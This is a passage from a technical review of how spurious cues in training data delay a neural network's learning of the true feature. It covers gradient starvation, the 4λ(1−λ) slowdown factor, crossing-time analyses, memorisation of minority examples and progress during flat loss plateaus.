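The effect looks solid. Barsbey and colleagues found it on several image datasets, with other optimisers including Adam, and with a pretrained vision transformer on CelebA. Changing the learning rate shifted accuracy on balanced data by up to about 50 percentage points, and it mattered more in larger networks. On handwritten digits whose colour matched the label 97.5% of the time, the accuracy gap between the best and worst learning rates was about 4 points for a fully connected network, 23 for ResNet18 and 31 for the deeper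 ResNet50.

The exact delays that Qiu and colleagues measured are therefore harder to generalise, because their default learning rate for Boolean data was 0.0001 and a different rate might well have given different delays. Barsbey and colleagues did not measure how long models took to reach a fixed core correlation, so their results do not show how much a higher learning rate would shorten the delay.

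### Several cues at once, and Transformers

Real data usually contain more than one imperfect cue. Paren also used the three-layer network and small Transformer from the single-parity experiments, and trained both with versions of Adam on inputs with up to six features. Each feature is a parity over about half of the bits in its own block, so a 10-bit feature is a parity of degree 5 and its other five bits are noise.

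In the experiments with only two features, one feature had 8 bits and matched the label on 85% of examples. The other had 6 to 12 bits and matched it on 50% to 100% of examples. With at least 80,000 training examples, both architectures learned to use the more accurate feature in every combination, even when it was the harder one. The Transformer needed more training steps as the dataset grew.

The results were worse when Paren put five weak features beside one perfect feature. Each weak feature was right on 60% of examples, and their errors were independent, so a majority vote of all five would be right about 68% of the time. Training ran for 100,000 steps on batches of 256. With 8,000 fixed examples, both architectures fitted the training data almost perfectly, but what they learned about the perfect feature depended on its size:

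- When the weak features had 4 or 6 bits each, both architectures struggled to use the perfect feature once it had 10 bits or more.
- When the weak features had only 2 bits each, both failed only once the perfect feature had 14 bits.

With a single feature and no cues, both architectures had reliably learned parities of up to 16 bits from 8,000 examples, in a tenth of the steps. The cues may not account for the whole drop from 16 bits to 8, because the five 6-bit weak features also add 30 bits to the input, and the network would have to search through these even if they were pure noise. Paren did not run the obvious control, in which the weak features are right only half the time. Extra noise bits usually had little effect in the two-feature experiments, but their effect was largest when data were scarce, as data are here.

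The comparison between easier and harder cues has the same problem. The perfect feature survived longest next to the easiest weak features, which seems to contradict the finding that easier cues do more harm, but these 2-bit features also add only 10 bits to the input instead of 20 or 30. Qiu and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the input length fixed.

When Paren replaced the 8,000 fixed examples with an unlimited supply, the three-layer network improved in every case. The Transformer often got worse, and it failed on the most complex versions of the perfect feature with both fixed and unlimited data. Cues only partly explain this. Trained on fresh examples of a single parity for 10,000 steps, the same Transformer reached 78.5% accuracy at 10 bits and did no better than chance at 12 bits or more. With 8,000 repeated examples, it learned the 16-bit parity perfectly in the same number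 of steps. Paren attributes this difference to slower optimisation on more varied data. The Transformer's failures on fresh data are therefore not a measure of the delay caused by cues.

A final dataset had five features of 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 bits, which were right on 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 100% of examples respectively. Paren arranged the errors so that each harder feature was right wherever the easier ones were, so combining the weaker features by a vote gains nothing. No network came close to 100% on test data. With 8,000 examples, a narrow Transformer came closest at almost 78%, roughly what the 8-bit feature alone would give, while most of the three-layer networks memorised the training set. With larger datasets, the three-layer networks did better than the Transformers.

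Paren links this pattern to *Trapped by simplicity* (Peters, Deng and colleagues, ICLR 2026), which showed that Transformers favour simple functions so strongly that one can construct noisy datasets on which they fail to learn the correct function. In Paren's experiments, the same tendency helped when the alternative was memorising noise and hurt when the only accurate feature was complex.

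## Why does a learned cue slow the core feature?

A network that predicts the label from the cue already classifies most training examples with some confidence. These examples have little effect on the weights, so the gradient that would teach the network the core feature becomes weaker. Qiu and colleagues analyze this when the cue and the core feature are both parities. They explain why the network learns the cue first, what it then outputs, and how much gradient remains for the core feature.

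### The cue's larger gradient at the start

In the skewed data, the correlation between a product of bits and the label equals the product's weight in the core feature plus (2λ − 1) times its weight in the cue. The same rule holds for any function of the input, since each is a weighted sum of such products. The gradient at initialisation is the average of the label times a function of the input, so it equals the gradient for the core parity alone plus (2λ − 1) times the gradient for the cue parity alone. The cue's part is the same on core bits as on noise bits, so it cancels in the core feature's Fourier gap, the difference between the gradients on relevant and irrelevant bits. The core feature's gap is therefore the same as it would be without a cue, while the cue's gap is 2λ − 1 times that of a single parity of the same degree.

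With 21 bits, the single-parity gaps were 0.062 at degree 4 and 0.0030 at degree 10, so a degree-4 cue has a larger gap than a degree-10 core feature once λ exceeds about 0.52. The table gives the same comparison for other cues, with the core feature still at degree 10.

| Degree of the cue | λ above which the cue's gap is larger | Cue's gap divided by core's gap at λ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.501 | 278 |
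| 4 | 0.524 | 16 |
| 6 | 0.622 | 3.3 |
| 8 | 0.818 | 1.3 |

At λ = 0.9, it takes about 26,000 examples to detect the bits of the degree-4 cue in a single neuron's first gradient, and about 7 million to detect those of the core feature. The ratio of the cue's gap to the core feature's gap grows like n^((c−s)/2), where n is the input length and c and s are the degrees of the core feature and the cue.

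These exact thresholds hold only for starting weights of +1 and −1, but Qiu and colleagues drew theirs uniformly from an interval in their experiments. Barak and colleagues found numerically that, for small inputs, other starting weights give gaps of similar size with non-negligible probability. This can fail at very high degrees, as Shoshani and Shamir showed for normally distributed starting weights. For a one-bit cue and a two-bit core feature, the formula gives a ratio of about √n. LaBonte and Muthukumar proved a head start of at least that size, ignoring logarithmic factors, for starting weights that point in random directions. The order of learning is therefore better established than the exact λ at which it changes.

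### The best prediction from the cue alone

Suppose the network has learned the cue and nothing about the core feature. Whatever the cue bits are, the label agrees with f_s with probability λ. If the network outputs z·f_s, its average loss is

λ·log(1 + e^(−z)) + (1 − λ)·log(1 + e^z).

Let φ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which is the probability the network in effect assigns to the cue's answer. The derivative of the loss with respect to z is φ(z) − λ. The loss therefore falls as z grows until φ(z) = λ, and rises after that. Solving for z gives the best output that uses only the cue:

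log(λ/(1 − λ)) × f_s.

The network should be exactly as confident as the cue is reliable. At λ = 0.9, the best output is about +2.2 or −2.2. At λ = 1, no finite output is best, because greater confidence always lowers the loss.

### The gradient left for the core feature

Suppose the network's output is the sum of this best cue-only prediction and a remainder that is still close to zero. The margin is then log(λ/(1 − λ)) on majority examples and the negative of that on minority examples. The factor 1/(1 + e^margin) scales each example's effect on the weights, and it equals 1 − λ for a majority example and λ for a minority example.

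The majority makes up a share λ of the examples, and each has influence 1 − λ, so the group's total influence is λ(1 − λ). The minority makes up a share 1 − λ, and each example has influence λ, so its total is the same. In the eight-input example with the core feature x1x2, setting λ = 0.9 gives each majority input probability 0.225 and influence 0.1, and each minority input probability 0.025 and influence 0.9. Probability times influence is 0.0225 for every input.

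Once each example counts according to its influence, the data are uniform again, and the cue no longer predicts the label. The remainder of the network receives the same gradient as it would without a correlated cue, but a smaller one. The total influence is 2λ(1 − λ), compared with ½ when every example has margin 0. The ratio of the two is

4λ(1 − λ).

| λ | Size of the cue-only output | Influence of a majority example | Influence of a minority example | Gradient left for the core feature | Training time if progress is proportional to the gradient |
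|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.96 | 1.04 |
| 0.8 | 1.39 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 1.6 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.36 | 2.8 |
| 0.95 | 2.94 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.19 | 5.3 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.04 | 25 |
| 1 | no limit | 0 | no such examples | 0 | never learned |

The factor equals 1 − (2λ − 1)². Since 2λ − 1 is the correlation between the cue and the label, this is the share of the label's variance that the cue leaves unexplained. The same calculation with the squared loss, where the best cue-only output is (2λ − 1)·f_s, gives the same factor, so the slowdown is not specific to the logistic loss.

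Larger steps cannot fully make up for the smaller gradient, because its sampling noise shrinks less than its signal. The signal shrinks to 4λ(1 − λ) times its former size, but the noise shrinks only to √(4λ(1 − λ)) times. Detecting the core bits in a gradient therefore takes 1/(4λ(1 − λ)) times as many examples, whatever the step size, which is about 25 times as many at λ = 0.99.

A learned cue should still slow Adam less than SGD, because Adam rescales its steps. When noise dominates the gradient, Adam's slowdown should be only the square root of SGD's, or 1.7 instead of 2.8 at λ = 0.9. The direction of this difference matches Vasudeva and colleagues' finding that Adam learned more of the core feature, although they used a staircase, which this calculation suits less well.

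### Comparison with the measured delays

In the experiments, the correlation made little difference until λ reached about 0.8. Qiu and colleagues suggest that this is because the cue's initial gradient exceeds the core feature's only when the correlation is strong enough, and because a strong correlation makes it much harder for the network to learn the core feature or unlearn the cue.

Initial gradients explain the delay poorly. With a cue of degree 4 and a core feature of degree 10, the cue's gradient is larger from λ = 0.53, far below the point where delays become visible. If initial gradients set the threshold, it should also vary widely with the cue's degree. The predicted threshold rises to 0.82 for a cue of degree 8, so initial gradients may matter more for hard cues. But a larger gradient on the cue does not reduce the gradient on the core feature, so it causes no delay by itself.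 Similarly, in LaBonte and Muthukumar's analysis, the core weights grow slowly early in training, but the cue does not yet suppress them.

The factor 4λ(1 − λ) fits the measurements better. It removes only 4% of the gradient at λ = 0.6, about a third at 0.8, nearly two thirds at 0.9 and 96% at 0.99. The curve has no actual threshold. Delays of a few per cent are probably just hard to see when repeated runs differ, especially with parities.

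The account also explains why easier cues usually cause longer delays. The gradient shrinks only after the network has learned the cue, so a cue that it learns sooner weakens the gradient for longer. For example, suppose the core feature would take 100 epochs on its own, progress is proportional to the gradient, and λ is 0.9:

- If the network learns the cue after 10 epochs, it learns the core feature after 260.
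- If it learns the cue after 50 epochs, it learns the core feature after 189.
- If it learns the cue after 90 epochs, it learns the core feature after 118.

This simple model predicts only a small delay when the cue is nearly as hard as the core feature, but Qiu and colleagues found a substantial one, so something else probably contributes. One possibility is that the cue uses up neurons. Once a neuron's cue weights are so large that the cue bits alone determine whether it is active, the population gradient on its core weights is zero, and the neuron no longer helps find the core bits. Qiu and colleagues note that this might prevent a small network from learning the core feature at all. It is unclear how much it adds to the delay in their 100-neuron networks.

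### Assumptions and proofs

The algebra is exact if the cue and the core feature use separate bits and are both balanced between +1 and −1. It is still uncertain whether a real network reaches the state the algebra describes.

The derivation holds only if one part of the network computes the cue and a separate part learns the core feature. Qiu and colleagues observe this separation in their trained networks, but they do not prove it and expect a proof to be difficult.

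It also needs the cue part to have reached its best output. Qiu and colleagues prove that the network learns the cue first for a modified training procedure, adapted from Barak and colleagues, when the cue has a much lower degree than the core feature. The procedure updates the hidden layer in one large step, sets weights with small gradients to zero, and then trains only the output layer.

Fortunately, the slowdown doesn't depend on the cue part being exactly at its best output. If the cue part outputs z·f_s for some other z, the gradient left for the core feature is

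2 × [λ·φ(−z) + (1 − λ)·φ(z)].

At λ = 0.9, this is 1 at z = 0, 0.63 at z = 1, 0.36 at the best output of 2.2 and 0.23 at z = 4. Learning of the core feature therefore slows gradually as the network learns the cue, and slows further if the network's outputs become overconfident. Barsbey and colleagues explain that large learning rates help because overconfident outputs make the minority examples dominate the updates. By this formula, overconfidence weakens the gradient towards the core feature, so any benefit would have to come from updates that reduce the network's reliance on the cue, or from taking larger steps.

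The last assumption is that the rest of the network still outputs almost nothing. This is reasonable for parities, where the network makes no visible progress on the core feature for a long time. It is less reasonable for staircases, because the network can learn the first terms of the core feature while still learning the cue. Even for parities, the factor changes once the core feature begins to affect the output.

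For a one-bit cue and a two-bit core feature, LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that a network trained with ordinary SGD learns the cue first and that the cue then suppresses the core feature. Their full proof requires the share of minority examples to shrink towards zero as the input gets longer. For a fixed λ, they analyse a simplified model of a single neuron. If the core part is absent, the cue part of this neuron settles at the same output, log(λ/(1 − λ)), and the examples then have the same total influence, 2λ(1 − λ). But they treat an upper bound on the growth of the core part as its actual growth, and they leave out all interaction between neurons. So neither group has proved the factor 4λ(1 − λ) for a whole network under ordinary training at a fixed λ.

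### Gradient starvation

Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues had described how learning one feature can weaken the gradient for another before this calculation, in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), and called it gradient starvation. They analysed a class in which every example has one feature and only some also have a second, assuming that a straight boundary can separate the classes. If 10% of the examples have the second feature, a network that is 99.99% confident from the first feature is at most 72% confident on an example with only the second. They also trained a network on photographs of brightened dogs and darkened cats. It classified all the altered test images correctly, but only 43.2% of the unaltered ones.

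*Gradient Starvation* (2020) generalizes the idea. It defines one feature as starving another if strengthening the first reduces the network's response to the second at the end of training. It proves that this happens for two features of unequal strength when training links them. The proof assumes two classes and a network so wide that its weights barely move, which makes the output almost a linear function of the weights. Such a network does not develop new features, so the theorem does not cover the search for relevant bits that makes parities slow to learn. The theorem also describes only the final response, not the length of a delay.

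The same work tests the mechanism by adding a penalty on large outputs to keep the network from becoming too confident. On handwritten digits whose colour matched the label in 80% to 90% of training examples but only 10% of test examples, the penalty raised test accuracy from 23.7% to 68.4%. A quarter of the labels were wrong, so the highest possible accuracy was 75%. The network with the penalty still learned the colour but was less confident in it, and the digit's shape could outweigh it. The experimenters chose the penalty's strength using the test data, so the gain is probably somewhat overstated. On CelebA, a variant of the penalty with four tuned settings raised worst-group accuracy from 40.4% to 83.2%, while average accuracy fell from 94.6% to 91.6%.

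## How does the strength of the correlation set the length of the delay?

The factor 4λ(1−λ) gives the size of the gradient at one moment in training. Turning it into a length of time means following the weights from the start until the core feature takes over. LaBonte and Muthukumar do this for a core feature of two bits and a cue of one bit, in inputs of d bits. (As before, λ is the majority share, the reverse of their notation.)

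Their network has one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, and SGD trains both layers together on fresh batches. Every neuron starts with a weight vector of the same small length θ, pointing in a random direction, and an output weight of +θ or −θ. Four neurons are enough to compute the core feature, because

x1x2 = ½(|x1 + x2| − |x1 − x2|)

and two ReLU neurons make one absolute value. A neuron with a positive output weight should therefore point along x1 + x2, and a neuron with a negative one along x1 − x2. Call the part of the weight vector in this useful direction the core weight, and the weight on x3 the cue weight.

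### How the cue gets ahead

Training begins with a very short phase in which the gradient pushes each neuron's cue weight towards the sign of its output weight. A typical cue weight starts about √d times smaller than the output weight, so one with the wrong sign soon crosses zero. This takes about 1/(η√d) steps, ignoring logarithmic factors, where η is the learning rate.

Once the signs match, the cue weight grows exponentially. In each step it increases by roughly η times (cue weight + θ), while the core weight increases by at most about η times (core weight + θ/√d), again ignoring logarithms. Both grow by a similar percentage per step, but the core weight starts from a base √d times smaller, or 100 times smaller for an input of 10,000 bits.

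The core weight's disadvantage comes from how rarely the core bits matter to a neuron. They can switch it on or off only if the rest of its weighted sum is already close to zero, which happens on about one input in √d at the start. The cue bit correlates with the label by itself, so the cue weight doesn't depend on such coincidences. After about log log d/η steps, the network's predictions match the cue on almost every input. (log log d is below 3 even for a million bits.)

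Most of the training time falls in the next phase. Majority examples now have margins near some value m and minority examples near −m, where m is roughly the average squared cue weight. The cue weight changes in each step by about

η × cue weight × (λ − φ(m)), with φ(m) = 1/(1 + e^(−m)).

The bracket shrinks as m grows, so the network learns the cue more slowly. The bound on the core weight's growth contains a factor e^(−m), so the core feature now lags because of the network's confidence as well as its own late start.

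### What the theorem proves

LaBonte and Muthukumar's main theorem covers the case where the minority share falls faster than 1/log d as the input length d grows. It also requires a small learning rate η, small starting weights, more than about (log d)^5 neurons and batches much larger than d(log d)^6/θ². Under these conditions, majority accuracy tends to 1 and minority accuracy tends to 0. The theorem describes the network after about log d/η steps if the starting weights shrink like a power of d, and after log d/(η log log d) steps if they shrink only like a power of log d.

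The proof builds on an earlier analysis by Margalit Glasgow, which showed that the same kind of network learns XOR in about log d/η steps when there is no cue. The cue therefore still dominates at about the point where the network would have learned XOR without it. But with the larger starting weights, the run is shorter than Glasgow's by a factor of log log d. With the smaller ones, the run is as long as Glasgow's, but LaBonte and Muthukumar think that small starting weights slow the learning of XOR further, so the cue may not cause all of the delay.

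The condition on the minority share comes from the last phase. By the end of the run, m has reached about log log d, so φ(m) is about 1 − 1/log d. The bracket λ − φ(m) is then about 1/log d minus the minority share, so the cue keeps growing only if the minority share is below about 1/log d. This limit is 0.22 for 100 bits and 0.07 for a million bits. These numbers are only a rough guide, because the theorem concerns the limit of long inputs and leaves its constants unspecified. The analysis of the two earlier phases holds for any fixed λ above 0.5.

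### Fixed correlation and the crossing time

If λ stays fixed while d grows, the cue stops growing when φ(m) = λ. At that point m = log(λ/(1−λ)), which is again the best cue-only output. If the cue weight overshoots this level, it shrinks, which weakens the suppression and makes it easier for the core feature to grow.

LaBonte and Muthukumar tested this idea in simulations with 100 input bits, 10 neurons and a learning rate of 0.05. Their illustration of the phases shows strongly suppressed core weights at λ = 0.9. When they made the minority share large enough, the cue weights rose and then fell, and several neurons learned the core feature around step 500. In similar runs with 50 neurons and a large minority share, the network eventually classified both groups perfectly. These are single runs of very small networks, and they call the evidence preliminary.

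To estimate when the core feature overtakes the cue, they reduce the network to a single representative neuron. The core weight of this neuron grows exponentially, at a rate equal to its squared output weight times the total influence of the examples. With the cue at its resting level, the total influence is 2λ(1−λ). They also assume that the output weight always has the same size as the cue weight, which rests at √γ*, where γ* = log(λ/(1−λ)). The growth rate is then

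R = 2λ(1−λ)γ*,

and the core weight, starting from w₀, reaches the size of the cue weight at

τ* = log(√γ*/w₀)/R.

Time here is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. The table uses w₀ = 0.001, a typical starting value in the simulations, where θ is 0.01 and √d is 10.

| λ | γ* | Growth rate R | Crossing time τ* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.19 | 33 |
| 0.75 | 1.10 | 0.41 | 17 |
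| 0.9 | 2.20 | 0.40 | 18 |
| 0.95 | 2.94 | 0.28 | 27 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.09 | 84 |
| 0.999 | 6.91 | 0.014 | 571 |

At a learning rate of 0.05, 18 units of time are about 370 steps, and the time the cue takes to reach its resting level adds to that. The total is of the same order of magnitude as in the simulations, although the model drops constant factors, so it can't predict step counts.

For strong correlations, the crossing time grows a little more slowly than 1/(1−λ). Starting from λ = 0.9, each tenfold cut in the minority share makes it about five to seven times longer. The factor 4λ(1−λ) alone would predict about nine times longer between 0.9 and 0.99. The actual increase is smaller because a more reliable cue has a larger resting weight, which in this model also means a larger output weight, and this makes the core weight grow faster.

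### Why the formula fails for weak correlations

R is largest near λ = 0.82 and falls on either side. At λ = 0.6 it is about half its value at λ = 0.9, and at λ = 0.5, where the cue is uncorrelated with the label, it is zero. Taken literally, this means a network would never learn XOR without a correlated cue, which contradicts both Glasgow's theorem and LaBonte and Muthukumar's own simulation of that case.

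The error comes from assuming that the output weight equals the cue weight. Under this assumption, a weak cue, which has a small resting weight, also means a small output weight, and this slows learning of the core feature. In a real neuron of this kind, training keeps the output weight about as large as the whole weight vector, including the core weight, so it can equal the cue weight only while the cue weight makes up nearly all of that vector. The assumption also fails in the simulations, where the neurons that learned the core feature were those with small cue weights, and their output weights were unrelated to the cue.

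If we instead hold the output weight fixed, the growth rate is proportional to 2λ(1−λ), and the delay lengthens steadily as λ rises from 0.5. This agrees better with Qiu and colleagues, who found that the correlation had little effect at low λ and caused no extra delay there. I would therefore use the crossing-time formula only for strong correlations, and even then mainly to describe how the delay grows.

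### Why the core feature can still win at λ = 0.99

The theorem is consistent with Qiu and colleagues' finding that networks eventually learn the core feature perfectly even at λ = 0.99. It describes the network only at about log d/η steps into training, and Qiu and colleagues trained for longer.

The two results also treat λ differently. In the theorem, λ approaches 1 as the input gets longer, whereas in the other result it is fixed at 0.99. The core weight starts at about θ/√d, so log(√γ*/w₀) is roughly ½ log d + log(1/θ). For a fixed λ, the crossing time is therefore at most a constant multiple of log d, and extending the theorem's run by a constant factor should be enough to reach it. If the minority share shrinks like 1/(log d)², R shrinks with it, and the crossing time stays finite but exceeds the length of the run by a factor that grows with d. The theorem proves a delay but doesn't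 establish what happens if training continues.

*Bias in Motion* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion for a fixed correlation in a different solvable model, where the cue alone classifies 90% of the examples correctly. The model first aligns with the cue, then over a longer timescale turns away from it and aligns almost perfectly with the true rule.

### The last part of the delay

When the core feature overtakes the cue, the network still has to become confident in it. Qiu and colleagues give a formula for how much the cue slows this later stage. Suppose the core part of the network contributes a margin c on every example, and the cue part keeps adjusting to whatever output is then best. Compared with training without a correlated cue at the same c, the gradient that strengthens the core part is smaller by a factor that starts at 4λ(1−λ) when c = 0. As c grows, the factor rises to

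2√(λ(1−λ)),

which is the square root of the starting value. At λ = 0.9, it rises from 0.36 to 0.55 at c = 2 and eventually to 0.6. At λ = 0.99, it rises from 0.04 to 0.2.

The slowdown therefore eases as the network learns the core feature, but it doesn't go away. This fits Qiu and colleagues' observation that, for λ above 0.9, parity networks also converge more slowly after core correlation has begun to rise. Because the slowdown eases, applying 4λ(1−λ) to all of training overstates the delay, especially when the late stage makes up much of training.

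### Perfect correlation

At λ = 1, the cue's output has no fixed level at which to settle, so it can keep growing while the influence of every example shrinks. The core feature's gradient also shrinks but never reaches exactly zero. However, the network has no errors left that only the core feature could correct.

Shah and colleagues found an extreme case in an artificial dataset with one simple feature and 249 more complex ones. Wide networks relied on the simple feature alone. They still separated the two classes perfectly after the experimenters scrambled all the complex features, but their performance fell to chance when only the simple one was scrambled. The complex features in such data need not be very hard to learn. In the digit-and-vehicle images, for example, an image classifier reached 95.4% accuracy on the vehicles that the networks ignored.

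Lowering λ from 1 to 0.99 changes the outcome more than lowering it from 0.99 to 0.9, at least with unlimited data. A cue that is wrong once in a hundred examples causes a long delay, but a perfect cue removes the training signal that would end the delay.

### The effect on the cue itself

Besides changing the gradient left for the core feature, a stronger correlation makes the cue quicker to learn. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's model, the cue weight initially grows at a rate of about λ − ½, which is 0.1 at λ = 0.6, 0.4 at 0.9 and 0.49 at 0.99.

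In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) find a related effect in linear networks. They use the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which describes how each weight update changes the outputs on all examples. The kernel splits the output into patterns called eigenfunctions. With a fixed kernel and squared loss, a network learns each pattern independently, at a speed set by the pattern's eigenvalue.

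Their data consist of large majority clusters and small minority clusters. Directions that point towards larger clusters have larger eigenvalues. For example, suppose there are two classes, each with one majority and one minority cluster. The four cluster centres lie in perpendicular directions at distance 1 from the origin, and the variance within each cluster is 0.1. By their formula, the network learns the majority directions 3.7 times as fast as the minority directions at λ = 0.9, and 5.7 times as fast at λ = 0.99.

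The imbalance also persists after training. In the same example, at λ = 0.9, the final weight is 0.82 on a majority direction and 0.33 on a minority direction. At λ = 0.99, the weights are 0.83 and 0.05. If the clusters had no internal variance, all the weights would be equal, whatever the cluster sizes.

Lim and colleagues also examined small ReLU networks and image datasets including Waterbirds. The patterns with the largest eigenvalues depended mostly on the cue, such as the background behind a bird. But the theory fits the Boolean tasks poorly, since a linear network cannot represent XOR or search for the bits of a parity. The perpendicular clusters in the example are also a simplification, because they leave out any resemblance between a minority cluster and the majority cluster with the same cue but the opposite label.

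When the correlation is strong, the cue's faster growth probably adds little to the delay. As λ rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the cue's initial growth rate increases by less than a quarter, while the gradient left for the core feature falls by a factor of nine.

### When the data run out

With N training examples, about (1−λ)N belong to the minority. Because a learned cue raises the number of examples needed to detect the core bits, the dataset is worth only 4λ(1−λ)N examples without a correlated cue. For the 20,000 examples in some of Qiu and colleagues' parity runs, this gives:

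| λ | Minority examples | Equivalent number of examples without a correlated cue |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4,000 | 12,800 |
| 0.9 | 2,000 | 7,200 |
| 0.95 | 1,000 | 3,800 |
| 0.99 | 200 | 792 |

A stronger correlation also leaves fewer exceptions to memorise. A network with 20 inputs and 100 hidden neurons has about 2,200 parameters, or roughly one per exception at λ = 0.9 and eleven per exception at λ = 0.99. Memorising the exceptions may then be easier than finding a parity of degree 10.

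Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, isolate this effect in a linear model. The cue is right on 90% of the training examples and has a larger scale than the core feature, so the model learns it first. If the inputs contain nothing else, the model then shifts to the core feature and classifies examples correctly whether or not the cue is right. If each example also carries its own random noise, the model uses that noise to memorise the examples where the cue is wrong. The training loss then falls to zero, so training no longer pushes the model to learn the core feature.

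The theorem applies in the limit of large datasets and almost no weight decay. With enough noise dimensions and a strong enough cue, the trained model's predictions on new examples follow the cue. This holds for any λ above 0.501, so the final result in this setting hardly depends on the strength of the correlation and depends mainly on whether the model can memorise.

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) show in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* that a linear model can depend on the cue even when it has no more parameters than training examples. They attribute this to a preference for large margins. A cue with a large scale gives most examples a large margin with only a small weight, and the model can use the noise dimensions to fit the exceptions. Lim and colleagues find that the cue can still dominate when a penalty limits the margins, so this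 preference is probably only part of the explanation.

In deeper networks, the memorising may be localised. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) identifies a small set of neurons that is critical for memorising minority examples, which helps explain why accuracy on these examples is high in training but poor on new ones.

How a temporary delay becomes permanent is easiest to see in Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*. Grokking is the sudden improvement on new data that some networks show long after they have fitted their training data. The model has one weak but perfectly reliable core feature and k noise features unrelated to the label. If k is smaller than the number of examples N, and there is no weight decay, the time to learn the core feature is about

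log(1/c₀)/(2ε(1 − k/N)),

where c₀ is the core feature's initial contribution to the output and ε is its scale. This has the same form as LaBonte and Muthukumar's crossing time, with the logarithm of the starting value divided by a growth rate.

The factor 1 − k/N is the share of the label's variance that the noise features cannot fit. For a cue, that share is 4λ(1−λ). If the two effects multiply, as they do in ordinary linear regression, then combining a cue with λ = 0.9 and half as many noise features as examples would leave 18% of the variance and slow the learning of the core feature by a factor of 5.6. This is an extrapolation, since Gning and Dohmatob's data contain no cue and their core feature is given directly as an input, so the model doesn't have to find it.

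As k approaches N, the time in the formula grows without limit. Once k exceeds N, the noise features alone can fit every label, and without weight decay the model effectively stays at chance on new data. At that point, adding examples would help but training longer doesn't.

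## Does learning of the core feature begin only after the cue has been learned?

Learning of the core feature does not always begin after the cue has been learned. With staircases, the network learns both features at once. With parities, accuracy rises as the network learns the cue, appears to stall for a long time, and then rises quite suddenly as the network learns the core feature. But weights can change in useful ways while accuracy stays flat, so learning of the core feature may begin before accuracy shows it. Several methods for removing a cue's influence depend on this timing, because they assume a period in which the network has learned the cue and little else.

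### Progress during a flat loss

A parity produces a flat loss even without a cue. In 2022, Barak and colleagues trained 15 network designs on parities of two to four bits. In nearly all of them, the loss stayed close to its starting level for most of training and then fell sharply. One possible explanation is blind search, in which random noise in the updates moves the weights until they happen to reach the solution. For a parity of k bits out of n, the number of training steps grew like n^O(k). This doesn't rule out blind search, because trying sets of k bits at random would take about as long.

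Other observations do count against blind search:

- In a million runs on the same task, none finished near the start. A blind search has the same chance of success at every step, so a few runs should have been lucky early on.
- Runs with the same starting weights took similar times even when they trained on different examples. The starting weights therefore mattered much more than luck in the sampling.
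- Beyond a certain width, adding neurons no longer shortened training. In a blind search, extra neurons would act as extra attempts.

Barak and colleagues also tracked the largest change in any weight since the start of training, and it rose steadily while the loss was flat. The same measure distinguished a network learning a parity from one training on pure noise.

They also analysed a simplified network, which shows how steady growth can leave accuracy unchanged. It splits the input into k groups, each with one relevant bit, computes a weighted sum for each group and multiplies the k sums. The population gradient on every irrelevant bit is zero. On a relevant bit, its size is the product of the relevant weights in the other groups. If all weights start at 1, each relevant weight w therefore grows at the rate

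w^(k−1),

which increases as the weights grow.

With four groups of 100 bits each, the relevant weights have grown by 41% halfway through training, but accuracy is only 50.03% because the 99 irrelevant bits in each group usually outweigh the relevant one. Accuracy stays below 51% until about 96% of the training time has passed. By then the relevant weights are five times their starting size, and the remaining learning happens quickly.

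The growth is harder to see when a network reuses a small dataset. In *A Tale of Two Circuits*, Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023) trained a network of 1,000 neurons on 1,000 examples of a three-bit parity with 40-bit inputs. The network fitted the training data but stayed at chance on new data until, much later, its test accuracy jumped to 100%. Before the jump, a much larger set of neurons determined its predictions. Afterward, six or eight neurons were enough to reproduce them all.

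On average, the weights of these six or eight neurons were about as large as those of the others until slightly before the jump. They then grew quickly while most of the others shrank. Learning may have started earlier than this suggests, because Merrill and colleagues measured the length of each neuron's whole weight vector, and early growth in three of its 40 weights could easily go unnoticed.

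Transformers also make progress while the loss is flat. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) trained a one-layer Transformer to read 16 numbers and output the first number, followed by the sum of each neighbouring pair (modulo 17). The network soon learned the easy part, copying the first number. The loss barely moved between about steps 50 and 150, but the network's attention, which sets how much each input position contributes to an output, shifted steadily towards the positions needed for each sum.

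Gopalani and Hu also found causal evidence that this hidden progress matters by changing the attention during training. When they multiplied the attention on the right positions by 10 from the start, the network learned the task sooner. When they multiplied it by 0.2 or 0.5, learning took much longer. Starting with the final attention weights and embeddings removed the plateau, while starting with the final feed-forward weights did not. However, the easy part of this task differs from a spurious cue because no training example contradicts it.

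### The plateau set by a cue

A cue adds a second plateau below the first. At λ = 0.9, the best cue-only output lowers the loss from 0.69 to 0.33, where it stays until the network can use the core feature. The loss at this plateau depends only on λ and is 0.50 at λ = 0.8, 0.20 at λ = 0.95 and 0.06 at λ = 0.99. At λ = 0.99, someone watching only the training curve could easily mistake the plateau for the end of training, since the network is already right on 99% of examples.

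Qiu and colleagues observed this order when the cue was a parity function of degree 4 and the core feature was one of degree 10. Spurious correlation rose sharply early in training, and the network's predictions matched the cue completely before the network had learned the core feature.

The weights suggest that a network starts learning the core feature before its output reflects it. In Qiu and colleagues' plots of single neurons, some neurons develop large weights on the cue bits at the start. Others never do, and their weights on the core bits grow gradually until the core feature appears in the output. Decoded core correlation, which measures what the hidden layer represents, also rises earlier than core correlation. Across their datasets, refitting the last layer on balanced data helped most early in training, when the hidden layer already held information that the output did not yet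 use.

For parities, even decoded correlation probably rises late. If even one core bit has no effect on the hidden layer, a new last layer cannot predict the label better than chance. The weights on individual bits are therefore the most sensitive measure of early progress.

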